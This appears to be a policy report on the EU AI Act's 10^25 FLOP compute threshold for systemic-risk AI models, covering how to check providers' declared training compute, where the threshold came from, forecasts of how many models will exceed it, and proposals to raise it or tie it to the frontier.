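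Energy use gives a third estimate of training compute. At the same speed, 10^25 FLOP takes nearly seven million chip-hours. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips alone would use nearly 5 gigawatt-hours. A provider that declared 10^24 FLOP and that much electricity would need to explain the discrepancy. Providers already have to document their models' energy consumption, and the AI Office can ask for the figures.

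Honest estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two between the two main methods. Comparing the estimates might therefore expose a company that declared a tenth of its real compute, but not one that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP after using 1.5 × 10^25.

Cloud companies hold better evidence, because their billing records already show which chips a customer used, for how long and on what kind of network. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested it on customers who were trying to disguise their work. Even when a customer hides nothing, the records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may also have used the chips for other things. The records also don't cover a developer's own data centres. Since the EU may lack the power to demand records held abroad, Erben and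 colleagues suggest that providers could volunteer them as proof.

Chips that count their own operations would solve part of this problem. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough were in use.

A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute also deserves a closer look, but its performance can't prove that the declaration is false, because honest developers' models vary widely in efficiency. Given the spread that Mertens and colleagues measured within companies, about one in five honestly declared models would look at least as efficient as a model whose provider used 3 × 10^25 FLOP but declared 9 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 would probably have looked suspicious too.

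Employees may know that a company has falsified both counts so that they match, which comparing documents would not reveal. Erben and colleagues want protected reporting channels for staff at cloud companies as well as at developers. Whistleblowers are also one of the few sources of information about undeclared training runs. Regulators could look for such runs by keeping a register of large computing clusters and requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers.

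In November 2026, three campaign and research groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders in an open letter for the capacity to check providers' claims. According to Uuk, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

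The Commission lets providers choose one of two methods for counting training compute, but the AI Office could use its existing powers to ask for both counts, along with energy use and chip-hours, and compare them. Regular access to cloud records would be much harder to get because the EU would need other governments to cooperate.

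## Whether 10^25 is the right number and who should change it

Accurate figures for training compute are of little use if the threshold is set at the wrong level. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it covered about four models, and one early critic thought it was too high. By 2025 it covered more than thirty, and most of the pressure was to raise it.

### Where the number came from

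In late 2023 the negotiators were still arguing about whether model developers should have any duties at all. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes this as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions before the political agreement of 8 December. Where exactly to set a threshold seems to have received much less public attention.

A negotiating text of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), already contains the 10^25 presumption and a power for the Commission to amend it. The text also proposes recitals explaining systemic risk and why models with at least a billion parameters may count as general-purpose, but it gives no reason for 10^25.

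Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* reports that, days after the agreement, the Commission told journalists it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. The Commission apparently did not discuss which existing models the number covered, and said companies were best placed to work that out.

The models that existed at the time suggest a likely reason for the choice. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give the number of notable models above each power of ten at the end of 2023, using Epoch AI's data:

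- 54 above 10^23 FLOP
- 19 above 10^24
- 4 above 10^25
- none above 10^26

If lawmakers wanted a round number that covered the leading models and little else, 10^25 was the only power of ten that fit. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of that year, took 5 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues also think the threshold was probably meant for models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time, but they had to infer this even though they were writing for the Commission's own research centre.

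The day after the agreement, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) objected that the 10^25 threshold was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. His count was about right, so he and the negotiators probably disagreed mainly about whether covering those few models was enough.

President Biden's executive order had used 10^26 five weeks earlier, also without explaining the number. The figure was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. No known model had reached 10^26, so the administration presumably wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. That would suit an order that mainly required companies to report what they were training, whereas the EU wanted duties for models already on sale. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month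 after President Trump revoked the order.

### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call 10^25 arbitrary may mean only that nothing special happens at that point. This is true of any threshold on a continuous scale, such as a speed limit or a voting age. Lawmakers had to choose some number, and a more precise one would have achieved little because honest estimates of the same model's compute can differ by a factor of two.

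A more serious complaint is that lawmakers never explained why they chose this order of magnitude. Recital 111 describes compute as one relevant approximation for capability when the Act entered into force, and calls the number an "initial threshold". The recital therefore gives reasons to use compute and to expect the threshold to change, but none for starting at 10^25.

Without an explanation for the number, it is hard to tell whether it is out of date, or in which direction. 10^25 is now too low if lawmakers wanted to cover only a handful of leading models, but too high if they wanted to cover every model as capable as GPT-4. Developers can now train such a model with much less compute than OpenAI used.

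### How many models exceed it

The number of known models above 10^25 FLOP grew from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later and about 30 by April 2025. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33, not counting modified versions of the same model. Epoch AI separately lists another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

Many of these entries are uncertain. Epoch AI has precise estimates for only 9 of the 33 models, rough ones for 14, and calls the other 10 speculative. When a developer has published too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that size, the true figure for a model such as Mistral Large, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.1 × 10^25, could be below the threshold.

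The 33 models come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The number of companies with systemic-risk duties therefore grows more slowly than the number of models.

To forecast the count to 2028, Kumar and Manning worked in three steps:

1. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that.
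3. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.

The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three columns of figures count all models released by the end of the year, while the last counts only that year's new models.

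| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to 2020–2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. However, they had used data from the same years to build the method, which weakens the test. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar median of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its estimates ranged from about 10 if AI investment disappointed to about 80 if it boomed.

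The forecast by Erben and colleagues is far less certain. Across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, its intervals for the number of models above 10^25 range from 25 to 2,007. The low end is below the roughly 30 models Epoch AI had already counted in April 2025. The high end is about 17 times the top of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026. A regulator could not plan its staffing from such a wide range, though even the lower forecasts imply a lot of work.

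These figures differ from the number of models that the AI Office must supervise. Some models are available only in China, companies withdraw old models, and the Act may not treat video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as general-purpose. But Epoch AI's data leave out unannounced models and those that are not notable, and large modifications can create new models with duties of their own.

### Reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it

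The main reason to lower the threshold is that reaching a given level of capability takes less and less training compute. Suppose the Commission wanted to keep covering models as capable as a typical one trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed halves every eight months, which is among the slower estimates, the threshold would now have to be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

That would bring in many models. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, though some would fall short of 4 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues point out that a lower threshold might need a cut-off date to exclude old models. Otherwise a mediocre model from 2022 could trigger the same duties as an efficient one from 2026.

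Growth in training compute is a reason to raise the threshold. In December 2023, the largest known model had been trained with five times the threshold amount of compute. If the largest training runs have since grown four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would have to be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP to keep the same ratio.

Both calculations start from the same number in the same month, but three years later their results differ by a factor of roughly 1,400 to 2,800. No single number can serve both purposes, and 10^25 now serves both poorly.

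The AI Office's limited staff is another reason for a higher number. Its model evaluation unit had only 36 people in July, and Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2026 is about two models for each of them. A higher number also makes sense because society adapts. Once companies have used capable models to find and fix the flaws in their software, another model with the same skill can do less damage. This argument is weaker for biological weapons than for hacking, because a company can patch a program within days, but developing a vaccine and making enough of it takes much longer.

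The choice therefore depends on whether the threshold is meant to track the current frontier or mark a fixed level of danger. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the first reading, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

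But the same Commission document lists easier development of chemical and biological weapons among the systemic risks, and says that models below the state of the art may pose such risks too, for example through their reach. Even the two examples in Article 51(3) support opposite changes to the number. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because large training runs become affordable for more companies.

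The threshold could rise as frontier models use more training compute, and the Commission could designate dangerous models that fall below it. But this approach would rely on the power to designate, which the Commission is not known to have used.

### The proposal for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. At each review, the regulator would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how fast training is becoming more efficient.

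The regulator would also have to look ahead. If frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it roughly doubles every six months, so a threshold that suits the market at one review would be too low by the next. Training a large model usually takes two to six months, and the rules shouldn't change partway through without warning. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds.

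A threshold of 10^26 would have covered far fewer models in mid-2025. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a compute estimate, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. GPT-4.5 is a borderline case because Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the persuasion researchers used an estimate of 2.1 × 10^26. The change would also have matched the number in the three American state laws.

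On Kumar and Manning's forecast, raising the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of growth in the number of models above it. At the end of 2024, 24 models were above 10^25. The median forecasts are 24 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues want to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so 10^26 may already be slightly too low for their purpose.

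Raising the number also has a drawback, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt more efficient new models as well as old ones. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and few people would now worry much about exempting it. But a new model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP benefits from two and a half years of better methods. If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, the new model is equivalent to one trained with more than 7 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods of GPT-4o's day, which is more compute than Grok-3 used.

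Raising the threshold too far would also be hard to reverse. Companies would welcome the increase, but if tests later showed serious dangers in models below the new threshold, lowering it would impose duties on providers that had planned without them. Some of those providers would already have released their models' weights.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Regulators could avoid repeatedly deciding on a new threshold by tying it to the largest known training run. In a version Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would look up the largest existing model every three months, and the rules would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Their median estimate is that this would cover about 15 new models a year, with no growth over time. The AI Office could plan its staffing around that number, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35.

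If the threshold depends on the largest known model, one company can raise it sharply. Before Grok-3, the largest known model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which would have put the threshold at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have risen ninefold at the next update. Only 6 of the 25 models with estimates on Epoch AI's list reach the new level. New models as large as GPT-4o would have been exempt, even though models of that size would have been no less capable than before.

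Companies could also exploit the rule. A developer could raise the threshold for everyone, including its own smaller models, by announcing an enormous training run, or keep the threshold low, to its competitors' disadvantage, by keeping its largest run secret. The AI Office should know the true figures from providers' notices, but publishing a threshold of exactly a tenth of the largest run would reveal that run's compute, which the company might regard as a trade secret.

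Erben and colleagues suggest following the trend across several frontier models, which would solve part of this problem because no single run could move the threshold far. But if developers learned to make better models without more compute, the threshold would stay where it was while the models below it became more capable.

### Three years without a change

The Commission can change the number on its own initiative by adopting a delegated act under Article 51(3). The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much quicker than amending the AI Act. It also gives national governments an obvious place to apply pressure.

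France and Germany sought a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Mistral is the only European company on Epoch AI's list. Its two models on the list were trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would exempt both.

Bertuzzi reported that support for a revision extended beyond industry lobbyists to experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is well known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and wanted to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

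The Commission's internal priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis. The first item on that list, a regulation on enforcement procedures, became law this summer, but the threshold review has had no such result. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

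The European Parliament and Council also left the number unchanged. Their amendments of July 2026 skip Articles 51 to 55, and the number is in Article 51. The amendments could ease the AI Office's staffing problem by requiring that it get "adequate resources", though this does not bind those who set the EU budget. They also give the Office more work, since it now supervises most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

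As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a delegated act under Article 51(3). The Act sets no deadline for one, but it does require the Commission to review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission published the first of these reviews on 22 May, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. If the compute threshold had a similar deadline, the Commission would at least have to explain why it was keeping 10^25.

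Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, but they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff, because fixed reviews can miss a sudden breakthrough and companies can time their releases around them. The drawback is that developers would be less certain about when the rules might change. The AI Office is the obvious candidate for this role, but it would need staff for it as well as for evaluating models.

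Until the Commission raises the threshold, rebuttals are the only way to exempt a model above 10^25 FLOP that is no longer near the frontier. If the Commission accepted them readily and published its decisions, the effective threshold would rise without a delegated act. But each provider would have to make its case separately, to the same small office whose workload a higher threshold is supposed to reduce.
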